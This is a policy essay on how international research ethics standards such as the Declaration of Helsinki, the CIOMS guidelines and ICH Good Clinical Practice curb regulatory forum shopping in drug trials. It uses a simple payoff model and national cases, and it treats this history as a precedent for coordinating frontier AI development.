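# International harmonization of research ethics standards as a precedent for coordinating frontier AI

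## Forum shopping in research and the international standards meant to limit it

Countries regulate medical research on human beings under different laws, so a company that picks a country for a drug trial also picks the rules. In Australia, a trial can begin within 70 days after the sponsor (the company or institution that starts a trial and is responsible for it) finishes the protocol, the document that fixes how the trial will run. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets an application to test a drug take effect after 30 days, but ethics review and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrolls. The 70-day and 13-month figures come from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plan to win early trials back from abroad.

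Fast review is not necessarily weak. DCRI (2026), a clinical research institute at Duke University, credits Australia with high-quality data and "a remarkable safety record", and attributes its speed to quick ethics review within the hospital or university and a simple notice to the regulator. In China, by contrast, HHS says researchers can start testing some cell and gene therapies in people once they have the interest and the funding, with some loss of oversight and quality control, while a comparable American trial might wait years. A sponsor can therefore run much the same study under slow, strict review or fast, light review, and may gain a year or more by choosing the second.

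Since the 1960s, physicians, regulators and international bodies have written common standards, partly to narrow such differences. These include the Declaration of Helsinki, the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), the guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and the World Health Organization (WHO) framework and registry for human genome editing. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training, testing and using them, raises a similar problem because its developers can also choose where to work. Medicine's sixty years of experience offer evidence on whether common standards can keep research from moving to the places with the weakest rules.

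### What counts as forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing where to do research because the rules, or their enforcement, are weaker there. The phrase comes from litigation, where a party looks for the court most likely to favor it. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, applied it to sponsors who choose among ethics committees. They objected to for-profit committees because the sponsor is the committee's client and, under weak regulation, market criteria can decide which committee gets the work. This objection applies even when the sponsor and all the committees are in the same country.

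Cross-border forum shopping in research has several names, including regulatory triage, offshore research and helicopter research, which all appear in the WHO expert committee's recommendations, *Human Genome Editing* (2021). The newest term is "ethics dumping", which Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues trace to the European Commission in 2014. TRUST's *National and International Compliance Tools* (2017) applies it to deliberate exploitation and also to exploitation by people who know too little about research ethics. People in the second group are not forum shopping, and training might correct their behavior, but a sponsor that has read and compared the rules needs a different incentive.

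Plenty of research goes abroad for good reasons. *Industry-sponsored clinical research outside high-income countries* notes that most of the world's disease burden lies outside rich countries, which can speed recruitment, that a trial in Russia, Argentina or China may cost half what it costs in the United States or Western Europe, and that companies want to test drugs where they hope to sell them. It also lists a more troubling reason, which is that complex regulation at home is slow. The WHO committee accepts that research abroad can be legitimate, for instance when it addresses global inequities in health and science, but does not accept avoiding responsible oversight as a justification. It condemns such avoidance most sharply when residents of the better-regulated country benefit from the research.

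Motives are hard to observe, and a single decision usually mixes several. One workable test is whether the sponsor would still go abroad if both countries had the same rules and enforced them equally. The sponsor of a malaria trial clearly would, because it needs a place where malaria is common. A sponsor that leaves to avoid duplicate ethics reviews would not. According to HHS, dozens of committees may each review the same protocol in American trials that have many sites and no federal funding. A sponsor that avoids this duplication has moved because of the rules, but its participants may be no worse protected. The number of trials that moved abroad is therefore a poor measure of harm.

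Host countries have their own reasons to keep their rules light. Foreign trials bring training, infrastructure and money, and a country that tightens its rules alone can lose those trials. *Regulating international clinical research* (Aguilera, DeGrazia and Rid, 2020) describes two cases. In 2012 India required sponsors to provide free care to participants injured during a trial, whether or not the trial had caused the injury, and trial registrations fell sharply. Chile's Law 20.850 of 2015 went further than the international guidelines. It presumes that the study caused any confirmed injury and requires sponsors to supply a treatment free after the trial for as long as it remains useful. Registrations of drug trials in Chile then fell from an average of 95.5 a year to 75.8.

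Aguilera and colleagues think the law probably caused the drop, because it was immediate, it was concentrated in the late-phase trials to which the new costs mostly apply, and global trial numbers were growing at the time. They concede that the numbers are small and the period short. The registrations also don't show where the missing trials went, or whether anyone ran them. Still, the incentive to move trials is clear. *Towards achieving transnational research partnership equity* argues that when only a few jurisdictions add burdensome requirements, even well-justified ones, those who control research money can fund work elsewhere. A government that wants stronger protections therefore has good reason to want its neighbors to adopt them too.

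### Ethics committees, soft law and three ways to connect national rules

A *research ethics committee* is a body that must approve a study on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, and FDA rules let it approve a protocol, require changes or reject it. That power comes from national law, but *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working* points out that in many low-income countries, laws requiring such review are missing, incomplete or poorly enforced.

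*Soft law* consists of written standards that are not binding by themselves but can be written into laws, contracts or professional rules. The CIOMS guidelines, for example, tell researchers to submit every study on people to an independent committee, but this instruction has no legal force in a country that has not adopted the guidelines.

*Harmonization* means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same, so that one piece of work satisfies them all. The main example in drug research is Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the ICH standard for designing, running, recording and reporting clinical trials, set out in guideline E6. The ICH adopted the current version on January 6, 2025, and the FDA issued it as US guidance that September (Sidley Austin, *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*, 2025).

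Under *mutual recognition*, a jurisdiction accepts another's review or test result in place of its own, even where their rules differ. European Union members have had such a procedure for licensing medicines since 1995, according to WHO's 2020 working draft *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products*. Reliance is a looser arrangement. Under the WHO definition quoted in *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition*, a regulator gives weight to another's work but still makes its own decision.

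Harmonization and mutual recognition can have opposite effects on forum shopping. A sponsor gains little by choosing between two countries that apply the same rules equally well. But if a strict country recognizes a lax country's approvals, the sponsor can get approval in the lax country and use it in both. Recognition is safe only among reviewers of roughly equal quality, and the WHO draft accordingly lists trust and harmonization among the factors that make reliance work.

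An *acceptance condition* is a rule that lets someone use a result, for example to license a drug, only if the work behind it met a stated standard. The clearest example is an American regulation in force since October 2008. A sponsor may run a trial abroad without the FDA's prior permission and later submit the data in support of an American application, but the trial must have followed GCP, including review by an independent ethics committee and the informed consent of participants (FDA, 2012). The FDA must also be able to check the data by inspecting the site if it sees the need. The agency has no authority over hospitals in other countries, but because it has authority over the American market, a sponsor that wants to sell there has to run its foreign trial to this standard.

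### A simple model of the sponsor's choice

A small model shows how these tools differ. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the sponsor's payoff from running a study in a given country be

payoff = aV − C − M − pS

Here V is the value of the result, and a is the chance that the people who matter, usually a regulator in a large market, will accept it. C is the cost of complying with the local rules, including delay, and M is the cost of moving the work. The last term, pS, is the expected penalty, where p is the chance that somebody catches and punishes a breach and S is the size of the punishment. For illustration, V is 100 and pS is zero.

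| Where the sponsor runs the study | a | C | M | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, slow and strict review | 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| Abroad, fast and light review | 0.95 | 8 | 5 | 82 |
| Abroad, after harmonization | 0.95 | 18 | 5 | 72 |
| Abroad, after the home market adopts an acceptance condition | 0.50 | 8 | 5 | 37 |

At first the sponsor moves, because its payoff is 82 abroad and 75 at home. Harmonization raises the cost of compliance abroad from 8 to 18, which lowers the payoff there to 72, so the sponsor stays. Complying abroad is still a little cheaper than complying at home, but moving would cost more than the sponsor would save. In this example, any compliance cost abroad above 15 is enough to keep the sponsor at home. If moving costs almost nothing, the rules have to match almost exactly to have the same effect.

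The acceptance condition leaves the foreign rules alone and cuts the chance that the result will count, here to one half. That is far more than the job needs. The sponsor already prefers to stay once a falls below 0.88. And the more valuable the result, the smaller the necessary cut: with V at 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, a loss of one percentage point in the chance of acceptance would keep the study at home. (This flatters the acceptance condition somewhat. Delay also costs more when the drug is worth more, so in practice C would rise with V, and the pull of the faster country with it.)

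One limitation of the model is that C combines the cost of protecting participants with the cost of pointless paperwork. A government can therefore win studies back by cutting either, and the payoff will look the same. With the numbers above, lowering C at home from 20 to anything under 13 would bring the sponsor back.

American policy in 2026 targeted two of these terms at once. Companies had a large incentive to run early trials abroad. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* reports that Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, take about seven months in China and 17 or more in the United States, and cost 32% to 52% less in China. Gardner (2026), in *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*, describes the June plan as an effort to entice companies to start early trials at home. The plan cuts C, which HHS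 says it will do without lowering safety or ethical standards. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) describes a further proposal to halve the application fee for drugs with at least one Phase 1 trial anchored in the United States.

In September four senior FDA officials told sponsors to treat a site that the agency cannot inspect as "a material factor in their regulatory strategy". BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports that an agency representative told the trade press the aim was to remove any "perception or reality" that a sponsor could cut corners by leaving the country. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* quotes the officials on audits that had found invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed adverse events.

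Neither effort required a treaty, because the United States can change its own costs and its conditions for accepting data. But inspectors need another government's permission to enter. Goodwin warns that friction with China could complicate access, in which case the FDA could only delay or refuse the application.

Some actors do not need anybody's acceptance. The WHO committee worried about clinics that set up in countries with little or no oversight and sell unproven treatments to travelers, as some already do with supposed stem cell therapies. Such a clinic gains from the patient's payment alone, so a is 1 everywhere. Its payoff is 80 at home and 87 abroad, and no regulator's acceptance condition changes either number. The remaining options are to raise the cost of operating in the lenient country or the chance of punishment, and both depend heavily on that country's government.

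### The four instruments

The four standards come from different bodies. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, wrote the Declaration of Helsinki as a statement of high-level principles. WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) gives the declaration's history. CIOMS's *International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans* (2016) explains that CIOMS began work with WHO in the late 1970s to show how those principles could be applied, particularly in poorer settings. The ICH brings drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry together to write technical guidelines. WHO set up its genome editing committee in December 2018.

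| Instrument | Author | Date | Legal status | Addressee | Term of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Helsinki | WMA | 1964; latest revision 2024 | Soft law | Physicians and other researchers | C abroad; also a, where a regulator requires compliance |
| CIOMS guidelines | CIOMS, with WHO | Editions of 1993, 2002 and 2016 | Soft law | Chiefly research ethics committees, also sponsors and researchers | C abroad |
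| Good Clinical Practice (E6) | ICH | 1996; latest revision 2025 | Soft law until a regulator takes it up | Regulators, sponsors and investigators | C abroad, and a |
| Genome editing framework and registry | WHO and its expert committee | Registry 2019; framework 2021 | Advice; WHO cannot set global policy | Governments, regulators and research institutions | C abroad, and p |

The last column shows what each instrument can do when somebody acts on it. A committee in a country without a research law may follow the CIOMS guidelines closely or not consult them at all. WHO's registry, a public list of genome editing trials, can raise p by making a study visible, but a national authority still has to supply S. The entries for a have also changed places in the law of the largest drug market. Until 2008, the FDA required foreign trials conducted without its prior permission to follow the Declaration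 of Helsinki. FDA's *Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2008) replaced the Declaration with GCP.

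## How the Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines set shared principles

The FDA could replace the Declaration of Helsinki in its regulations because no treaty bound the United States to it. The WMA's member associations, which represent doctors, approve each version of the Declaration. Governments did not write it and do not vote on it. The WMA could therefore list both China and Taiwan among the countries represented in the group that prepared the 2024 revision, which is hard to imagine in a body of states. The members can also agree to more than their governments would, because their agreement does not bind those governments.

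For most of the Declaration of Helsinki's history, the World Medical Association (WMA) addressed it to doctors. Jack Resneck, who chaired the workgroup that revised it, described the audience of the older versions as "WMA members and constituents" in the WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). The 2024 version calls on everyone involved in medical research to uphold its principles, including companies and teams without a doctor. In *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024*, Resneck (2024) acknowledges that some people question the WMA's authority over non-physicians. He answers that doctors have a duty to research participants no matter who runs the study. That duty is a good reason for doctors to speak up about other people's research, but a weaker reason for a company without doctors to listen.

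The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) covers medical research on people, and on human material or data that identify a person. Paragraph 10, the part most directly aimed at weak national rules, requires researchers to consider the legal and ethical standards of the countries where the research originates and where it takes place. It also provides that no national or international requirement should "reduce or eliminate any of the protections" in the Declaration. This makes the Declaration a minimum standard. A country may demand more, but a researcher in a country that lets trials start without ethics review still owes participants that review. The researcher can usually follow both the Declaration and a lax local law, because the law permits a weak study but doesn't require one. If a law orders something the Declaration forbids, the WMA wants the Declaration to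 prevail, but it cannot give the researcher a defense in court.

The Declaration also requires a research ethics committee to approve the protocol before the study begins. The WMA added independent committees to the Declaration in 1975. The 2024 text requires a committee to have enough independence, resources and training to resist pressure, and the authority to suspend a study it has already approved. Researchers must also register the study in a public database before the first participant joins. Registration prevents a sponsor that has found a lenient committee from hiding the study, although it gives nobody a veto.

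### How a text without legal force reaches practice

National law is the most direct route, and countries have used it very differently. *Regional and National Documents Reviewed*, a table from a comparison of rules on emergency medicine, shows which national documents cite the Declaration, the CIOMS guidelines or Good Clinical Practice. Belarus requires clinical trials to follow the Declaration strictly. Russia's national standard reproduces Good Clinical Practice and adds that research should follow the Declaration's principles. Canada's policy on research with humans cites all three texts, but of the three, Canadian rules require researchers to follow only Good Clinical Practice. The four American federal documents in the table cite none of them. A legal duty to follow the Declaration is therefore a poor guide to how well a country protects participants, since the United States has no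 such duty but sends inspectors to trial sites abroad.

DRZE's *Declaration of Helsinki*, a page from a German bioethics reference center, notes that laws around the world refer to different versions of the Declaration. The European Union's 2001 directive on clinical trials cites the 1996 version. Its 2014 regulation cites the 2008 version, although the WMA had issued a newer one in 2013. So when the WMA votes for a stronger protection, no statute changes automatically. A legislature could write "the current version" into its law, but that would give a private association the power to amend the law.

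These principles can also be enforced without legislation. The German Medical Association refers to the Declaration in its professional code, which makes it part of a German doctor's professional duties regardless of the law on trials. Funders can make compliance a condition of a grant. CIOMS tells journals to reject reports of research that broke recognized guidelines, and wants every publication to name the committee that authorized the study. The European Association of Science Editors has endorsed the World Medical Association's 2024 version of the Declaration. Rejection by a journal can hurt an academic whose career depends on publication, but it has much less effect on a company that only needs a license, and none on a clinic that only needs paying patients.

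The two texts probably influence studies most often through ethics committee members, who consult them while reading a protocol. In March 2026 a hospital ethics committee in Ankara let researchers analyze old birth records without asking each mother for consent. The resulting paper, *Short Interdelivery Interval and Neonatal Acid–Base Status, Postpartum Anemia, and Postnatal Depression*, cites CIOMS Guideline 10, on waivers of consent, as the ethical basis. It also cites the 2013 version of the Declaration, which the WMA had replaced 17 months earlier.

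### The revision of 2022–2024

The WMA's governing Council set up a workgroup in April 2022 under Resneck, a former president of the American Medical Association. The WMA counts 19 countries in the group but names only 18. Resneck's slides count associate members too, which may explain the difference. A smaller group drafted the text, and bioethicists advised.

The workgroup then held eight meetings on different continents, most of them on a single topic. It discussed research during pandemics in Tokyo, research in poor settings at the Vatican, and community involvement and post-trial care in Johannesburg. At the last listed meeting, in Washington, it consolidated the draft. The WMA also opened the text to public comment twice, in the winter of 2023–24 and the following summer, and 110 organizations responded, including some WMA members. In October 2024, 30 months after the work began, the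 General Assembly unanimously approved the revised text in Helsinki, according to The Publication Plan's *Redefining research ethics for a fairer future*. This was the tenth amendment since 1964, counting two notes of clarification.

Some of the changes are to wording, such as "participants" in place of "subjects", and others add duties. Researchers must now involve participants and their communities before, during and after a study, and must consider how its benefits, risks and burdens are distributed. Earlier versions mainly shielded vulnerable groups from research, so doctors often had little evidence on how to treat them. Researchers must now weigh the harm of excluding these groups against the harm of including them. Doctors may not use unproven treatments outside a study as a way to get around the protections for research participants. That provision addresses the kind of clinic that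 worried WHO's genome editing committee, although such clinics are the least likely to follow it.

When researchers from several countries collaborate, the Declaration of Helsinki now requires ethics committees in both the sponsoring country and the host country to review the study. This addition bears directly on forum shopping. The CIOMS guidelines already had a similar rule in 2016.

The workgroup considered permitting placebos more widely, a long-disputed question, but rejected the change after consultations in Latin America. It also considered requiring research to have "social value", but commenters found the phrase vague and thought that cultures would interpret it differently. The WMA settled on the statement that research should ultimately advance individual and public health. A text that doctors' associations everywhere can approve unanimously is likely to leave some hard questions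 for others to answer, and Resneck's slides describe the aim as keeping the document brief "while some thirst for specificity".

The Publication Plan, summarizing a report in *Science*, lists three complaints from critics of the revision: it does not ensure that participants and their communities benefit from research, it does not extend to epidemiological and behavioral studies, and it does not address research on data held by insurers and drug companies. The first complaint is too sweeping for participants, because the WMA strengthened the paragraph on post-trial care to require arrangements for continued access for those who still need a treatment that helped them, unless an ethics committee approves an exception. The complaint holds up better for communities. The complaint about data also holds up better, because the rewritten paragraph on databases covers data collected from research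 participants, and insurers' customers never agreed to be research participants.

### How CIOMS turns principles into rules

WHO and UNESCO founded CIOMS in 1949 as a nongovernmental organization. Its 45 members include medical associations, national academies of science and research councils (van Delden and van der Graaf, 2016, *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*). States have no vote in CIOMS either, although WHO collaborates on the guidelines and its staff commented on the 2016 draft.

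CIOMS revised its guidelines as research across borders grew. It published the first edition, *Proposed International Ethical Guidelines*, in 1982 and revised it in 1993, after the HIV epidemic had led to plans for large trials of prevention and treatment. Foreign-sponsored trials in poor countries then raised questions that the 1993 text did not answer, above all about what a control group should receive. The third edition, *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research involving Human Subjects* (2002), contained 21 guidelines and was meant particularly to help low-resource countries write national policies. The 2016 edition has 25 and also covers epidemiology and research on health data.

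The group that wrote the 2016 CIOMS guidelines had ten members, a chair, a scientific secretary and four advisers, one of them from the WMA. It met three times a year for three years, published a draft in September 2015, and received more than 250 pages of comments. Van Delden (2016), who chaired the group, explains in *Revising the 2002 CIOMS Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research Involving Human Subjects* that members argued until they reached consensus and kept the 2002 wording where they could not. A minority could therefore block both the addition of new protections and the removal of old ones. CIOMS's Executive Committee approved the text on November 29, 2016.

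Each guideline consists of a short rule and a commentary, which is usually much longer. In the rules, "must" carries more moral weight than "should". The commentary defines terms, gives examples and sets out exceptions, so that committee members reviewing a protocol have more specific guidance than a principle.

The principle of *responsiveness* is that research in a poor community should serve the people who live there. CIOMS Guideline 2 adds specific duties for the sponsor, the researchers and the public health authority. Before the study starts, they must ensure that it responds to local health needs or priorities. They must also make every effort to bring any successful product, and the knowledge gained, to that population. According to the commentary, a study violates the rule if the knowledge is mainly for the benefit of people elsewhere. CIOMS allows an exception for solidarity, and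 cites the early Ebola vaccine trials of 2014, which researchers ran in poor communities that had no outbreak.

The 2002 edition had a narrower version, which required that research respond to the host country's needs and that any proven product become reasonably available there. Van Delden and van der Graaf write that this was hard to apply, largely because it focused on benefits a trial may never produce. Most early trials don't yield a usable drug. The 2016 text therefore also counts knowledge, training and better health facilities, which a community can receive even if the drug fails.

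The second important rule for foreign-sponsored research is double review. Committees at the sponsor's site and the host site must both examine the study, the standards should be no lower than in the sponsor's country, and the host committee must have full power to refuse. A sponsor therefore can't avoid its own committee by moving a study abroad. In the sponsor's model above, double review adds the cost of home ethics review to the compliance cost abroad. With those numbers, the trial would stay at home if home review accounted for more than 7 of the 20 units. If it accounted for less, the sponsor would still go abroad, but two committees would be looking after the participants there.

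Double review has some weaknesses. A multinational company might name a subsidiary in a lenient country as the sponsor. The committee in the sponsor's country may know little about the place where the trial will run. Double review also takes extra time even when both committees are good, which is presumably why CIOMS recommends a single committee for studies at several sites within one country. The FDA's condition for accepting foreign data is lighter because it does not require a second review in the United States.

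### One trial under the 2016 guidelines

Suppose a company in a rich country has developed an insulin that patients inject once a month, and wants to test it against daily insulin in 600 people with type 1 diabetes. It chooses a poor rural district in another country, where recruitment is cheap and the regulator approves trials quickly. The clinics there often run out of daily insulin. The district hospital's ethics committee has three doctors, none trained in research ethics.

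The first question is whether the study responds to the district's health needs. Diabetes is present there, and a monthly injection might greatly help patients who cannot count on a daily supply. But suppose the new insulin needs constant refrigeration, which most of the clinics lack. CIOMS describes a very similar case as one that should raise doubts, in which a new treatment has features that would make it hard to use locally. The company and the researchers would have to consider changing the study, perhaps by testing a version that keeps at room temperature. If the company planned to sell the product only in rich countries, and the results would be of no use in the district, the committees should reject the study.

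Under Guideline 7, the company should involve local patients and health workers early in the planning. If they object to the number of blood tests, for example, the researchers must negotiate with them, but the patients and health workers cannot insist on a change that would make the results invalid. It helps to settle beforehand who decides if the two sides cannot agree, in which case the study may have to be abandoned.

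The committees then look at risk. Under Guidelines 4 and 5, the control group should receive an established effective treatment, and withholding insulin from people with type 1 diabetes would be far too dangerous to qualify for the placebo exception. So the company has to supply the control group with daily insulin throughout the trial, even if the district's supply is unreliable.

Under Guidelines 8 and 23, the company should help train and strengthen the untrained committee before the trial starts. The company must not pay the committee directly, and the funding must never depend on a decision about a protocol. CIOMS scales the duty to the project. A study of medical records calls for little or no contribution, while a large vaccine trial lasting several years calls for a considerable one. The insulin trial would be somewhere in between. This arrangement is awkward because the company is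 helping to create the body that will judge it. CIOMS also warns that local leaders may want sponsored research for the infrastructure it pays for. Separating the money from the decision reduces this pressure but does not remove it, since everybody in the district knows that the trial and its benefits depend on the committee's approval.

Both committees now review the protocol. If either refuses, the trial cannot go ahead there. The home committee might accept the science but demand more frequent checks for low blood sugar, while the district committee rewrites the consent form so that local patients can understand it. Any changes the district committee considers necessary to protect participants go to whoever is responsible for the whole study. The company registers the trial before it begins.

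The most expensive issue may be participants' care after the trial ends. Guideline 6 requires a plan to move them into ordinary care. If the trial only shows that the monthly insulin is no worse than the daily kind, the company has no duty to keep supplying the new product. But participants will still need insulin, and the clinics run out of it. CIOMS says that sponsors may have to continue a standard treatment they provided during a study, and that this duty is stronger when patients would otherwise lose basic capabilities and cannot get care locally. The company, the researchers and the community can agree on a time limit in advance. The committees have to decide whether that limit is adequate, and the guidelines do not specify a number of years.

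If the company does all this, its trial satisfies the guidelines even though it picked the country partly for its quick regulator. CIOMS does not forbid choosing a country for speed or price, but it tries to ensure that people there get comparable protection and some of the benefit, which also reduces the savings. If the company does none of this, the outcome depends on who else is involved. Ethics committees can halt a study they have approved, but CIOMS acknowledges that they generally cannot punish researchers. Where no law requires a committee's approval, the company can start the trial without it.

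### How far countries and researchers follow the two texts

Drug regulators generally recognize the Declaration. In *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, Skierka and Michels (2018) sent a questionnaire to 93 regulatory authorities between 2012 and 2014, and 32 completed it. Thirty of these called the Declaration relevant to their work. The exceptions were Canada, which said it had not adopted the Declaration, and the United States, which said it was guided by the ICH. Six authorities named Good Clinical Practice among their other standards, and only Zimbabwe named the CIOMS guidelines.

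The figure of 30 out of 32 probably overstates the Declaration's influence. About two thirds of the authorities did not complete the questionnaire, and those that care about the Declaration may have been more likely to respond. It is also easy to agree that the Declaration is "relevant". The Swiss regulator declined to fill in the form and replied that the Declaration serves to protect patients in trials, not to guide drug development or approvals.

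*Review of national research ethics regulations and guidelines* (Alahmad, Al-Jumah and Dierickx, 2012) covered 13 Arab countries in the Middle East and found ten research ethics documents from eight of them. Five documents cited the Declaration of Helsinki, four cited Good Clinical Practice and one cited the CIOMS guidelines. The review also checked each document against 19 protections drawn from the international texts. Qatar's document contained all 19, and Lebanon's law contained two.

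| Protection | Documents that include it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Informed consent | 10 |
| Review by an ethics committee | 9 |
| Ethical review of externally sponsored research | 3 |
| Compensation | 2 |
| Obligation to provide health care | 2 |
| Strengthening ethical and scientific capacity | 2 |

The protections that cost sponsors least have spread most widely. Consent forms and committee meetings cost much less than compensation or health care, and the experience of India and Chile suggests why a government might leave out the more expensive protections. Alahmad and colleagues argue that weak rules, together with good hospitals, will attract drug companies to the Arab region, and they report that its share of drug trials was rising while North America's was falling. They did not test whether the trials went to the Arab countries with the fewest protections. The wealthy Gulf states had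 some of the fullest rules and the best facilities, so the strictest countries may well have received many of the trials.

More countries have adopted rules since then. The Office for Human Research Protections' *International Compilation of Human Research Protections* (2009), a US government list, contained about 1,100 laws, regulations and guidelines from 92 countries. The office's *International Compilation of Human Research Standards* (2019) covered 131 countries. Part of the increase may come from better searching, and having rules in more countries does not mean that the rules agree. *Do National and International Ethics Documents Accord With the Consent Substitute Model* (2021) compared rules on emergency research with patients who cannot consent, using five conditions that bioethicists had proposed, such as a favorable balance of risk and benefit. Only one document met all five, and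 the national and international documents differed considerably.

There is less evidence about individual studies. *Adherence with reporting of ethical standards in COVID-19 human studies* examined papers from April and November of the first year of the pandemic. Among observational studies, which follow patients without assigning a treatment, 12.7% of the April papers and 18% of the November papers stated that the work complied with the Declaration or Good Clinical Practice. The presence or absence of such a statement doesn't prove whether researchers followed the standard. But the figures show that many journals published research on people without requiring one, which makes publication a weaker means of holding researchers to the standards.

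### Can a sponsor choose among the standards?

One objection is that a sponsor could choose whichever text suits its plan, cite it, and describe the study as meeting international standards. Common standards would then have created another kind of forum shopping, in which sponsors choose among texts instead of countries. *Ethics in practice*, a review of guidance on research in poor settings, covers nine general documents with global reach, including the Declaration, the CIOMS guidelines, Good Clinical Practice, a UNESCO declaration and reports from American, European and British ethics bodies, and there are national guidelines as well. The texts do differ on important points. CIOMS treats social value as the basic justification for research on people, while the WMA considered the phrase "social value" in 2024 and left it out.

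The texts mostly serve different purposes, so one study can follow several of them. The Ankara researchers used the CIOMS guidelines for their consent waiver because the guidelines have a detailed rule on waivers. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a review of such rules outside emergency care, found 13 national or regional documents and only one international one, the CIOMS guidelines. The WMA's adviser also worked with the CIOMS group to keep the 2016 guidelines in line with the Declaration. Paragraph 10 of the Declaration is meant to prevent researchers who accept the Declaration from using a weaker text as an excuse to do less.

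An ethics committee decides which standards to apply to a protocol, and a regulator decides which ones the data must meet, so a sponsor does not normally get to choose. Whichever standards the sponsor cites, a competent committee will still ask about the control group and about care after the trial. A weak committee may accept the citation without asking, which is one reason the CIOMS rules on training and double review matter.

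It also leaves the regulator free to pick the less demanding text. Paragraph 10 binds no government, as the FDA's switch to Good Clinical Practice shows. A sponsor can therefore gain more by finding a country whose regulator has chosen the less demanding text than by arguing with a committee about which text applies.

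## How the International Council for Harmonisation gets regulators to apply the same rules

Good Clinical Practice, which a regulator may choose over the Declaration of Helsinki, is an ICH text. ICH began in April 1990 as a joint project of drug regulators and research-based companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. The founders' main worry was wasted work, because regulators in the three regions required different data about the same drug, and a company that hoped to sell it in all three had to repeat tests.

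ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) describes stability testing as the most urgent case. To learn how long a drug keeps, a company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals. Each region had its own requirements, so companies ran several studies to answer the same question. Regulators also had separate rules for testing whether a drug harms reproduction, so companies spent more money and used more animals to repeat those tests.

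This was nearly the opposite of forum shopping, because companies wanted to sell in all three markets. They had to satisfy every regulator and could not escape a strict one by moving their work. That made agreement easier, since companies would save money and a regulator lost very little by giving up a redundant test. ICH did not set out to influence where companies run their trials, so any such effect is a by-product.

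### Who belongs and who decides

ICH's six founding members were three regulators (the European Commission, the FDA and Japan's health ministry) and the three associations of research-based drug companies in the same regions, according to RAPS's *ICH adds 14 new observers, adopts new guidelines*. ICH stayed small for 25 years. Canada and Switzerland gained seats on its steering committee in 2014, and Pink Sheet's *ICH Reformed At Last, Expects More Drug Regulators To Join In* reports that just before the reform, the members were three industry associations and regulators from five regions.

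On October 23, 2015, ICH became a nonprofit association under Swiss law and opened its membership to other regulators and to global industry groups. It had eight members and two observers that year. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2026). Nigeria and South Africa joined as full members in November 2025 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2025).

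The Assembly, which includes all members, adopts guidelines and admits new members. It tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote on a guideline, only the regulators may vote. A smaller Management Committee, which includes both regulators and industry, screens proposals for new guidelines, supervises the working groups and confirms their members. Canada, Switzerland and the founders have permanent seats on this committee, and other members can be elected to it. In 2018 regulators from China, Singapore and South Korea won seats, along with two more industry associations.

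An organization can have a good deal of influence in ICH without a vote. IFPMA, the international federation of drug manufacturers, is a non-voting observer, but it may send two delegates to meetings of the Assembly and the Management Committee. It may also appoint an expert and an alternate to each of the working groups, which draft the guidelines (IFPMA, 2024).

### Good Clinical Practice from proposal to national rule

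ICH has taken Good Clinical Practice (guideline E6) through its procedure three times. The 1996 version set out the duties of sponsors, investigators, monitors and ethics committees. A 2016 revision kept that text and added passages on electronic records and concentrating checks where the risks are greatest. The third version, E6(R3), is a full rewrite. ICH proposed it in a 2018 paper on "GCP Renovation" because researchers were using more types of study and more sources of data than the old text was written for.

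| Step | What happens | E6(R3), principles and Annex 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The Assembly picks a topic, and a small group writes a concept paper | Concept paper in November 2019 |
| 1 | Experts from regulators and industry agree on a technical document | 2019 to 2023 |
| 2 | All members, including industry, seek consensus on the document; regulators then adopt it as a draft | May 2023 |
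| 3 | Regulators consult the public in their own regions, and the experts revise the draft | 2023 to 2024 |
| 4 | The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final guideline | January 6, 2025 |
| 5 | Each regulator brings the guideline into its own rules | European Union in July 2025, United States in September 2025 |

Any ICH member or observer can propose a topic. The Management Committee reviews the proposals once a year, and the Assembly decides in June which to take up. Regulators can decide by majority vote if consensus fails, but as of 2021 the Assembly had approved every topic by consensus. A small group then has about two months to write a concept paper, which describes the problem and the issues to settle. Before anyone drafts a rule, the group also writes a business plan, in which it estimates the costs and benefits of harmonizing and assesses whether regulators could put the result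 into effect.

Step 1 takes the longest. A rapporteur leads the scientific discussion, and since the 2015 reform a separate regulatory chair has kept the group to its timetable and procedures. In a normal year the experts meet twice, for a week each time. ICH credits much of its success to informal contact around those meetings, such as evening caucuses, private talks to clear up misunderstandings, and well-timed coffee breaks. An expert who knows that a proposal would conflict with national law can say so while the wording can still be changed. The WMA has no equivalent, because its doctors don't run the agencies that might apply the Declaration of Helsinki.

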